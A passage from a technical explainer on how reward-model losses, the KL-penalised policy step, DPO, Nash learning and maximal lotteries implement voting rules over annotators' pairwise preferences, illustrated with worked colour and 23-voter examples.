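An and colleagues look for losses that make ordinary gradient-based training follow a chosen voting rule. Besides Copeland, they target the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts four of the 15 labels and red, blue, green contradicts five, so Kemeny ranks blue first.

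Counting disagreements gives a loss with flat steps, which provides no gradient to follow. An and colleagues replace the steps with smooth curves. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The Kemeny loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Kem}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

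and the Copeland loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cop}} = -y\,h(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad h(\Delta) = \tanh\!\Big[k\Big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\Big].$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes both curves steeper, and a larger $k$ makes $h$ level off sooner. The last term penalises large reward gaps.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the Kemeny loss provably approaches the share of comparisons on which the reward contradicts the label, as long as no rewards are tied. If the best-fitting parameters converge in that limit, the resulting ranking contradicts as few labels as any ranking the model can express.

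The results for the Copeland loss are weaker. For a single pair, the best reward gap is finite and favours the majority's choice. A second theorem shows that a smoothed count of each response's pairwise wins approaches the Copeland count as the smoothing vanishes. But this count is based on wins under the learned rewards, not under the annotators' majorities. The response with the highest reward wins every comparison, so the theorem does not show that training recovers the annotators' Copeland ranking.

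The Copeland loss approaches the Kemeny objective as the smoothing vanishes. In that limit, $h(\Delta)$ becomes 1 or −1 according to the sign of $\Delta$, and the first term becomes −1 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The total is twice the number of disagreements minus a constant. The penalty doesn't change the result, since shrinking all the rewards makes it negligible without affecting their order. In the 23-voter example, the Copeland scores are all tied, but both losses would lead to the ranking B, C, A.

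When the penalty is heavy, the rewards stay small and $h$ is nearly a straight line. The best rewards are then proportional to each response's net margin over all its opponents, which gives the Borda order if every pair has the same number of labels. So the same loss can produce either Borda or Kemeny, depending on its settings. A developer could get Copeland by keeping the heavy penalty and merging the labels by majority vote first.

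For linear rewards, even an exact Kemeny rule is not Pareto efficient. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with six annotators in which the features make it impossible to satisfy seven groups of preferences at once. One group is a single pair on which all six agree, and each of the others contains three pairs on which five agree. Reversing one of the three-pair groups adds a net four disagreements per pair, or 12 in total. Reversing the unanimous pair adds only six, so the Kemeny rule reverses that pair.

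A summary table by An and colleagues lists both linear Kemeny and majority-only rules as Pareto efficient. That holds when every response can have its own score, but the 2024 paper's counterexamples show that it fails for linear rewards. Linear Kemeny does satisfy pairwise-majority consistency and separability.

The experiments used consistent, nearly tied and cyclic synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine responses, each with its own free score. Bradley–Terry missed the Copeland winner in the cyclic and nearly tied cases. The Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to its settings in close cases. The Kemeny loss came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. When the labels came from a mixture of groups with different utilities, the Kemeny loss always ranked the Condorcet winner first if there was one, while Bradley–Terry often didn't.

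These tests did not use a language model or shared features. A larger model could be harder to train with the Kemeny loss because its gradient approaches zero for confident mistakes as well as for confident correct predictions. If a model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 3 points, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.95, while the Kemeny gradient is only about 0.05 with $\tau = 1$ and about 0.005 with $\tau = 0.5$. Lowering $\tau$ brings the loss closer to the voting rule but makes early mistakes harder to correct.

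### Guarantees, data and evidence

In the table, the first six rows concern linear rewards, and pairwise-majority consistency applies only when the model can express the majority's ranking.

| Method | Axioms met | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-based loss | Pairwise-majority consistency; not Pareto efficiency | Majority direction for each pair | Proof |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto efficiency | Pareto efficiency, pairwise-majority consistency, majority consistency, winner monotonicity | Majority directions and unanimous pairs; annotators' rankings must be linear | Proof |
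| Slack programs, slack kept | Pareto efficiency, pairwise-majority consistency, Condorcet consistency, majority consistency, for the compared responses only | Majority directions and unanimous pairs | Proof |
| Slack programs, slack dropped | None guaranteed | Same as above | 1.4% of enforced preferences reversed, against 17.5% for Bradley–Terry, on the questions used for fitting |
| Ordinary loss on balanced comparisons | Pareto efficiency, including for uncompared responses; not pairwise-majority consistency | Comparisons of equal length in every direction equally often | Proof for an ideal dataset |
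| Exact linear Kemeny | Pairwise-majority consistency, separability; not Pareto efficiency | Share of annotators on each side of every pair | Proof |
| Smooth Kemeny loss | Those of the Kemeny rule, restricted to rankings the model can express, as smoothing vanishes | Individual labels, equally many per pair | Proof; synthetic tests with 5 to 9 responses |
| Smooth Copeland loss | Majority direction for a single pair; no proof for a full ranking | Individual labels | Proof for one pair; same synthetic tests |

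## From learned rewards to the probabilities of responses

People who use a language model see responses sampled from its trained policy, not the reward model's scores. The policy produces some responses far more often than others. Whatever voting rule the rewards follow, policy training turns them into probabilities, and it can give a response that most annotators rank first a probability near zero.

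### The best policy under the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy step maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

If the policy can take any form, the best one is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Solving this formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

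Training therefore multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response that the base policy never produces still has probability zero after training, however much annotators would have liked it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

With an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, the rewards rise with the Borda scores. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the Borda order then determines which responses gain the most probability relative to the base policy. It does not determine which response is most likely. Suppose the base policy produces green 90% of the time and red and blue 5% each. If the five annotators compare every pair equally often, the rewards are still about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. At $\beta = 1$, training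 multiplies red's probability by 3.6, blue's by 2.6 and green's by 0.76, so the multipliers follow the Borda order. But the model still answers green 69% of the time, red 18% and blue 13%. Although all five annotators prefer red to green, red becomes the most likely response only when $\beta$ is below about 0.53.

The multipliers depend on $\beta$ as well as on the Borda scores. Red's score of 0.7 is 1.17 times blue's 0.6, but red's multiplier is 1.36 times blue's at $\beta = 1$ and about 21 times blue's at $\beta = 0.1$.

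### How a narrow lead becomes near-certainty

Now let the base policy give all three colours equal probability, so that only the rewards matter.

| $\beta$ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.0001% |

The rewards are the same in every row. At $\beta = 0.01$, the model would produce blue in fewer than one in ten trillion responses, although three of the five annotators rank it first.

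With only two responses, the effect has a simple formula. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first, the fitted reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the policy's odds in favour of the first response are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the odds among annotators to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the policy gives the majority's response when the base policy is equally likely to give either response.

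| Annotators' split | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In the Pell Grant example, where 20% of students need information about the grant, the chatbot would mention it about once in a million responses at $\beta = 0.1$.

A model trained without a penalty gives the majority's response every time, even when preferences split 51–49. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this example to argue that training needs a penalty or some other correction. They use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, and stress that a perfect reward model would not prevent it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states more generally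 that an unpenalised policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

Both Slocum and colleagues and the 2024 paper attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though a heavier penalty preserves more diversity. They argue that a single weight, $\beta$, controls both how strongly the penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely and how strongly it rewards the policy for staying close to the base policy. A developer who wants less influence from the base policy has to lower $\beta$, which also makes the policy more extreme.

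Merging labels by majority vote makes the problem worse because merged labels set no upper limit on the reward gap. Exact optimisation would then reduce the losing response's probability to zero at any value of $\beta$.

Xiao and colleagues find in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that ordinary training satisfies preference matching. Their finding therefore applies when $\beta = 1$ and the base policy gives the responses equal probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split among annotators becomes a 98–2 split in responses.

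Following the majority this closely can help if most of the disagreement is error. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error.

### Evidence from trained models

Several studies of finished models fit the prediction. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite research finding that language models often assign over 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a finding that models trained with RLHF can express a limited range of political views. But finished models differ in many ways, so these findings don't isolate the effect of the policy step.

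Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model to write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The doctor's name and gender, and the relative's connection to the doctor, were often the same from story to story. Variety in names is different from variety in opinions, but the formula applies to both. If annotators split evenly between two names, the formula leaves the base policy's relative probabilities for those names unchanged. If annotators split 52–48 and the base policy gives the names equal probabilities, the favoured name's probability rises to 69% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.97% at $\beta = 0.01$.

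Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran more controlled experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for each end of a cultural spectrum, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six spectrums, then tested each copy on new questions, including some on work and family, topics they had left out of training.

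With supervised training on the favoured answers, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini also made the trained side increasingly dominant. Most of the training labels were one-sided by design, so the experiments chiefly show how far a consistent signal spreads to new topics. They are weaker evidence about how training treats a divided group, though some RLHF runs used flipped labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions.

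The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt asked for it. With RLHF and DPO, the loss was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. The closed-form policy doesn't predict this loss, because it treats each prompt separately and a request for a collectivist answer is a different prompt with its own rewards, so the loss must come from parameters that the prompts share. In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the default answers, so a model that rarely gives a minority view by default may still be able to express it on request.

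### Objectives that preserve more variety

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight. With $\alpha$ as the weight on spreading probability and $\beta$ as the weight on responses that the base policy finds likely, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary policy. If the base policy gives each colour equal probability and $\alpha = 1$, the colour example gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11% for any $\beta$. The researchers got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality fell when they spread probability too widely.

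Xiao, Li and colleagues remove the base policy from the penalty, leaving only a reward for spreading probability across responses, and they apply it only to responses that resemble natural language. They measured how far the trained model's probabilities were from those implied by the reward model. Their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT with 1.3 billion. The method optimises something close to this measure, so an improvement was likely.

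Matching the reward model also differs from matching the annotators. In the colour example, the model would still produce green 11% of the time, although nobody ranks it first. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, then maximise the reward while keeping the policy close to that target. Within each perspective, the policy favours the same responses as ordinary RLHF. The developer therefore decides how much space a minority view gets, with or without survey data.

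### DPO without a reward model

DPO uses the closed-form policy in reverse. Any policy $\pi$ is the best one for the rewards $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$, up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted, so a developer can put the policy straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

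If the policy can take any form, minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting rewards and then applying the formula. In the colour example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a base policy that gives each colour equal probability, DPO also produces red 95% of the time. DPO therefore implements the same voting rule without a separate reward model.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with many comparisons, the ratios of DPO's probabilities to the base probabilities follow the Borda order. DPO therefore also depends on which responses the developers compare. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of annotator judge three responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparison set from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

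DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent when the models cannot represent every possible function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods, assuming that labels come from one true reward function. If the reward model can represent that function but the policy cannot represent the best response probabilities, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF optimises a distorted reward.

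Suppose the policy in the colour example must always give blue and green equal probability. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform base policy, RLHF gives red 56% and DPO gives it 54%. They differ because RLHF first learns separate rewards for blue and green and then averages them, while DPO fits one shared score to the labels.

The methods can also give different results when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward uses only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to be sparse can reduce this to roughly $k\log d/n$. If five of 1,000 features matter, these are about $1{,}000/n$ and $35/n$, ignoring constants. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO's implied rewards are also poorly calibrated for responses that the base policy rarely produces.

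### Answering like a randomly drawn annotator

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* concludes that, by its measure, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same effect as one that answers each query the way a randomly drawn annotator would. This would give minorities their proportional share, which seems to contradict preference collapse.

In the paper's setting, a query is a prompt with two possible responses, and $\alpha$ is the difference between their feature vectors. A person with parameter vector $\theta_n$ values the first response more than the second by $\theta_n\cdot\alpha$. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha)$. Its *impact* is

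$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\big(\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the queries that the model receives in use. Each person's expected benefit, compared with choosing by coin toss, is $\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta)$, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone.

The proof uses the balance condition for linear rewards, which says that the prediction errors, multiplied by the feature differences, add up to zero. Replacing the model's choice probabilities with the annotators' actual shares therefore leaves the impact unchanged. If each colour in the colour example has its own feature, the predicted and actual results match for each colour's total wins, such as red's average of 1.4 in its two contests, but not for each query.

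The result assumes that utilities are linear in fixed features, that every query has exactly two options, and that training and use involve the same mix of queries. The fit must also reach its minimum without a penalty on the weights, and the model must give each response with the probability that the fitted rewards predict, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and an indifferent base policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, red would win 1.95 contests instead of 1.4, and the result would no longer hold. Preference collapse and the random-annotator result therefore apply to different strengths of optimisation.

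Even an exact match doesn't protect every individual. When the researchers applied their measure to a dataset of judgments by 2,387 annotators, RLHF left some of them worse off than coin tosses would have.

### Strategyproofness, unanimity and false labels

As the noise in each annotator's labels goes to zero, the impact approaches that of a rule that is *strategyproof* (nobody can benefit from misreporting) and *unanimous*. If every annotator is also equally likely to label each query, the rule is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. With noisy labels, however, annotators can always gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences.

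A rule is "unanimous" here if it follows everyone's preferences when they are all identical. It doesn't have to respect a single preference shared by people who otherwise disagree, so linear training can be unanimous and still reverse the annotators' shared preference for $c'$ over $c$ in the six-response example. A penalty on the weights also changes the result, so training may not follow even identical preferences exactly.

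Strategyproofness depends just as much on the measure. Suppose one of blue's three supporters falsely claims to prefer green to red. Across the two-option queries, blue's wins stay the same, red's fall by 0.2, and green's rise by 0.2. The supporter prefers red to green, so the lie leaves them worse off.

The same lie can benefit a supporter when an ordinary policy chooses among all three colours. It lowers red to 6 Borda points, level with blue. With a base policy that gives each colour equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, blue's probability rises from 5% to 50%, and red's falls by almost the same amount. This benefits any supporter who clearly prefers blue to red. At $\beta = 1$, blue rises only from 38% to 41%, while green rises from 11% to 18%. The lie then benefits only a supporter who values red less than about a third of the way from green to blue. The incentive to mislabel therefore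 remains after the policy step, and in this example stronger optimisation (lower $\beta$) makes it much larger.

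## Training on pairwise preferences without a scalar reward

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't match every majority preference in a cycle, and neither can the rewards that DPO implies. Other methods keep the pairwise preferences as they are and search for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They implement a different voting rule, the maximal lottery.

### How often majorities form a cycle

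Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, only a cycle can prevent a reward function from agreeing with the majority on every pair. This result concerns only which response wins each pair. The five annotators' majorities contain no cycle, and rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green match all of them, yet the ordinary fit ranks red first. So training may not find a suitable reward function even when one exists.

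The paper also estimates how likely cycles are when at least three annotators each independently draw a strict ranking of $n$ responses. Every response has a positive weight, and an annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely. With a fixed number of annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

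With three annotators and equal weights, any three given responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. Non-overlapping groups of three are independent, so the chance of no cycle among $n$ responses is at most $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. A cycle therefore exists at least 43% of the time with 30 responses and at least 99.6% with 300.

Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses $n$ grows. This matters because a cycle among three poor responses hardly matters only when some other response beats them all. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ with three annotators, $n^{-2/3}$ with five, and $n^{-1}$ with any even number. This holds even when one response has a much larger weight than the rest.

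These results depend on having few annotators and many responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that cycles become near-certain as the pool of annotators grows, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses. Adding annotators can have the opposite effect. In the ranking process that Liu and colleagues describe, the share of a large population that prefers $a$ to $b$ is $a$'s weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is a Bradley–Terry model. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from chance variation in a small panel. A large population can also have cycles that remain however many annotators are added, for example if people like Ana, Bob and Carla are equally common, but the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens.

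### Maximal lotteries

Let $M(a,b) = P(a \succ b) - P(b \succ a)$ be the margin by which annotators prefer $a$ to $b$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over responses such that

$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } b.$$

If one draws a response from a maximal lottery $p$ and another from any other distribution, the expected margin is never against $p$. A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the loser pays the winner the margin. Because the game treats both players alike, neither can guarantee an expected gain, but a player who follows a maximal lottery has no expected loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such a strategy always exists, and a linear program can find it. Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed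 it in the 1980s. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique except when there are certain ties.

For the five annotators, blue beats both red and green by a margin of 0.2. Any lottery $p$ therefore has an expected margin of $-0.2\,(p(\text{red}) + p(\text{green}))$ against blue, which is negative unless $p$ puts all its probability on blue. The same argument applies to every Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent.

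The 23 voters in the first section do form a cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which gives margins of 1, 3 and 7 votes. The lottery must break even against each option:

$$p(B) = 7\,p(C), \qquad p(A) = 3\,p(C), \qquad 3\,p(B) = 7\,p(A).$$

The solution assigns probability 3/11 to A, 7/11 to B and 1/11 to C. In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most because C beats A by the largest margin, and C gets the least even though it is the Borda winner.

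Under maximal lotteries, an option can become less likely to be chosen when a voter ranks it higher. Suppose one of the voters who rank A, C, B moves C to the top. C now beats A by nine votes, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 3/13, 9/13 and 1/13. C's probability has fallen from 9.1% to 7.7%, so maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, which Borda satisfies.

A language model can produce so many responses that a single Condorcet winner may seem too much to expect. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore point to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. A Smith set always exists, and for a request to summarise the French Revolution it might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery never gives probability to a response outside the Smith set. If it did, restricting the lottery to the Smith set and rescaling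 it would produce a lottery that beats the original. The Smith set can be large, though, and for the 23 voters it contains all three options.

### Nash learning and self-play

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Rémi Munos, turned the same idea into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), earlier theoretical work had already looked for a policy whose output people prefer to that of any other policy, and the 2023 paper studied a version with a KL penalty. The method has four parts:

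1. A *preference model* replaces the reward model. It takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. Since it judges pairs, it can represent a cycle.
2. Two policies play a game. The payoff to $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that an annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$.
3. Each policy pays a penalty for departing from the base policy, so the payoff becomes
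$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$
4. Training looks for the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. With the penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium, and both policies are the same.

Training that repeatedly moves to the best response against the current policy may never settle. With the 23 voters and no penalty, a policy that always answers A would switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and repeat the cycle. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash training to image generators, avoids such jumps by also penalising departures from the previous policy. With small steps alone, the policies in a game like this one still spiral away from the maximal lottery, although their average over time approaches it.

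The algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, called Nash-MD, changes the opponent. At step $t$, it mixes the current policy with the base policy,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\eta\beta},$$

and then raises the probability of the responses that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

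Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The paper proves that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so developers don't have to store and average all the earlier ones. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set each response's probability separately, which a language model's shared parameters don't allow.

In 2024, Swamy, Dann and colleagues proposed SPO, a simpler method that needs only one policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe it as follows. The current policy produces several responses to a prompt. Each response's score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to the others in the batch. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the high-scoring responses more probable, and the process repeats with the updated policy. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

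SPO still gives each response a number, but that number depends on what other responses the policy is producing. In the colour example, red scores higher than blue only while green makes up more than a fifth of the responses. A policy that starts with equal probabilities therefore favours red at first. But green scores worst, so its probability falls, and blue eventually overtakes red. RLHF with a fixed reward model keeps the scores from the original comparisons, so it continues to favour red.

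Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The probability that a random annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, counting indifference as half, is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}M(a,b)$, where $M(a,b)$ is the margin. A policy that maximises its worst-case win probability therefore also maximises its worst-case margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and show that choice data are enough if indifferent annotators choose at random. They warn that this assumption would fail if annotators habitually picked whichever response came first.

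As long as the preference model is accurate, the target no longer depends on how often each response appears in the comparison data. Borda scores, by contrast, depend on the mix of opponents. But the preference model has to generalise to pairs without labels, and errors on those pairs can change the result.

### How the KL penalty changes the winner

With the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

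This is the formula for the RLHF policy with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. If the base policy gives the three colours equal probability, the five annotators' preferences lead to these equilibria:

| $\beta$ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

At $\beta = 1$, red is slightly ahead of blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner. Blue leads only when $\beta$ is below about 0.43. So Condorcet consistency holds for the unpenalised game, but only approximately for a trained policy, and only when the penalty is weak. The values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable with those for RLHF, because win rates stay between 0 and 1 while fitted rewards are unbounded.

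### Tests on a small language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with SPO by asking the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they simulated a population, drew 2,048 comparisons from it, and trained one copy of the model with each method.

When the population matched the five annotators, RLHF chose red with probability close to 1, and SPO chose blue with probability close to 1. After the researchers removed green, both methods chose blue. With the cyclic preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always produced green, an arbitrary choice.

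The results match the theory, but the setting is almost as simple as a three-option game worked out on paper. SPO looked up the vote shares in the dataset instead of using a learned preference model, so the experiment didn't test the part of Nash learning that has to generalise. The researchers also drew a tenth of each SPO batch uniformly from the colours and increased a bonus for varied output. Both changes could have helped produce the even split in the cyclic case. SPO ran for 30 epochs and the RLHF policy for four, both without a KL penalty.

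Maximal lotteries satisfy only a modified version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, although the paper presents the experiment without green as evidence that they satisfy the condition itself. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, the rule behind maximal lotteries is the only one that satisfies versions of independence, Pareto efficiency and equal treatment of voters. Their independence condition covers the collective comparison of two lotteries, which here depends only on the margins between the options in them. The chosen lottery can still depend on which other options are available. For the 23 voters, it gives B 64% and A 27% when C is available, but gives A 100% when C is removed, because A beats B by one vote.

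### Copies and bare majorities

Adding exact copies of an option to a maximal lottery does not change the other options' probabilities. A copy of blue has the same margin as blue against every other colour and ties with blue, so the two can split blue's original probability in any proportion. Under Borda, however, three copies of blue were enough to change the winner.

Near-copies, however, can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose annotators split exactly evenly between X and Y, and the developers add Y′, which is Y with a comma corrected. If one annotator in 10,000 switches from X to Y′, Y′ beats X by 50.01% to 49.99%. If Y′ also beats Y among those who notice the comma, it takes all the probability. The clone-robust Bradley–Terry loss limits such jumps, but only relative to a chosen measure of distance.

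The same sensitivity affects minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty goes to zero, Nash learning mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it mixes at least three if there are also no ties. Since Condorcet winners are rare in their model, they conclude that the method can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation. But the probability each response gets depends on the margins in the cycle and can be far from the size of any group. When there is a Condorcet winner, every other response gets zero probability, even if it is some group's favourite, as red is in the colour example.

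*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects to both methods using the case of two responses. Without a penalty, Nash learning and RLHF both always produce the majority's preferred response, however small the majority, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. A KL penalty makes this change more gradual. If the base policy produces the two responses equally often, the equilibrium odds of the first are $e^{(p - 1/2)/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer it and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a 51–49 split, the model produces the majority's response 52% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 73% at $\beta = 0.01$. The result therefore depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$ as much as on the annotators.

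### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues instead want the policy to reflect how many annotators rank each response first, which they call *population-proportional alignment*. If a share $w_i$ ranks response $i$ first, its probability must be at least $\alpha w_i$ for some positive $\alpha$, which may depend on the population. Proportionality is exact when $\alpha = 1$. A second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting the rest of its ranking, and the limit is lower for smaller groups. Their method also satisfies monotonicity and a version of Pareto efficiency in which a response that everyone prefers to another must be at least as probable.

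Picking a random annotator and following that person's first choice would satisfy all four axioms. However, pairwise shares don't determine how many people rank each response first, as an earlier example with two groups of four annotators showed. They do give an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the response's worst result:

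$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j).$$

The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(i) = u_i / \sum_j u_j$. In the colour example, the limits are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. They add up to 1, so the policy matches the first-choice shares exactly. For the 23 voters, the limits are 8/23, 11/23 and 10/23. These add up to more than 1, and the match is only approximate.

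| Option | Ranked first by | Maximal lottery | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 27% | 28% |
| B | 39% | 64% | 38% |
| C | 26% | 9% | 34% |

Every first choice gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, here 79%. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. The guarantee can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee more than $2/M$ of the proportional share in every case.

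The bound on manipulation is also loose, since it allows a group of 20% to raise its favourite's probability to as much as 60%. But the lie that worked against Borda backfires here. If one of blue's supporters claims to prefer green to red, green's limit rises from 0 to 0.2, and blue's probability falls from 60% to 50%.

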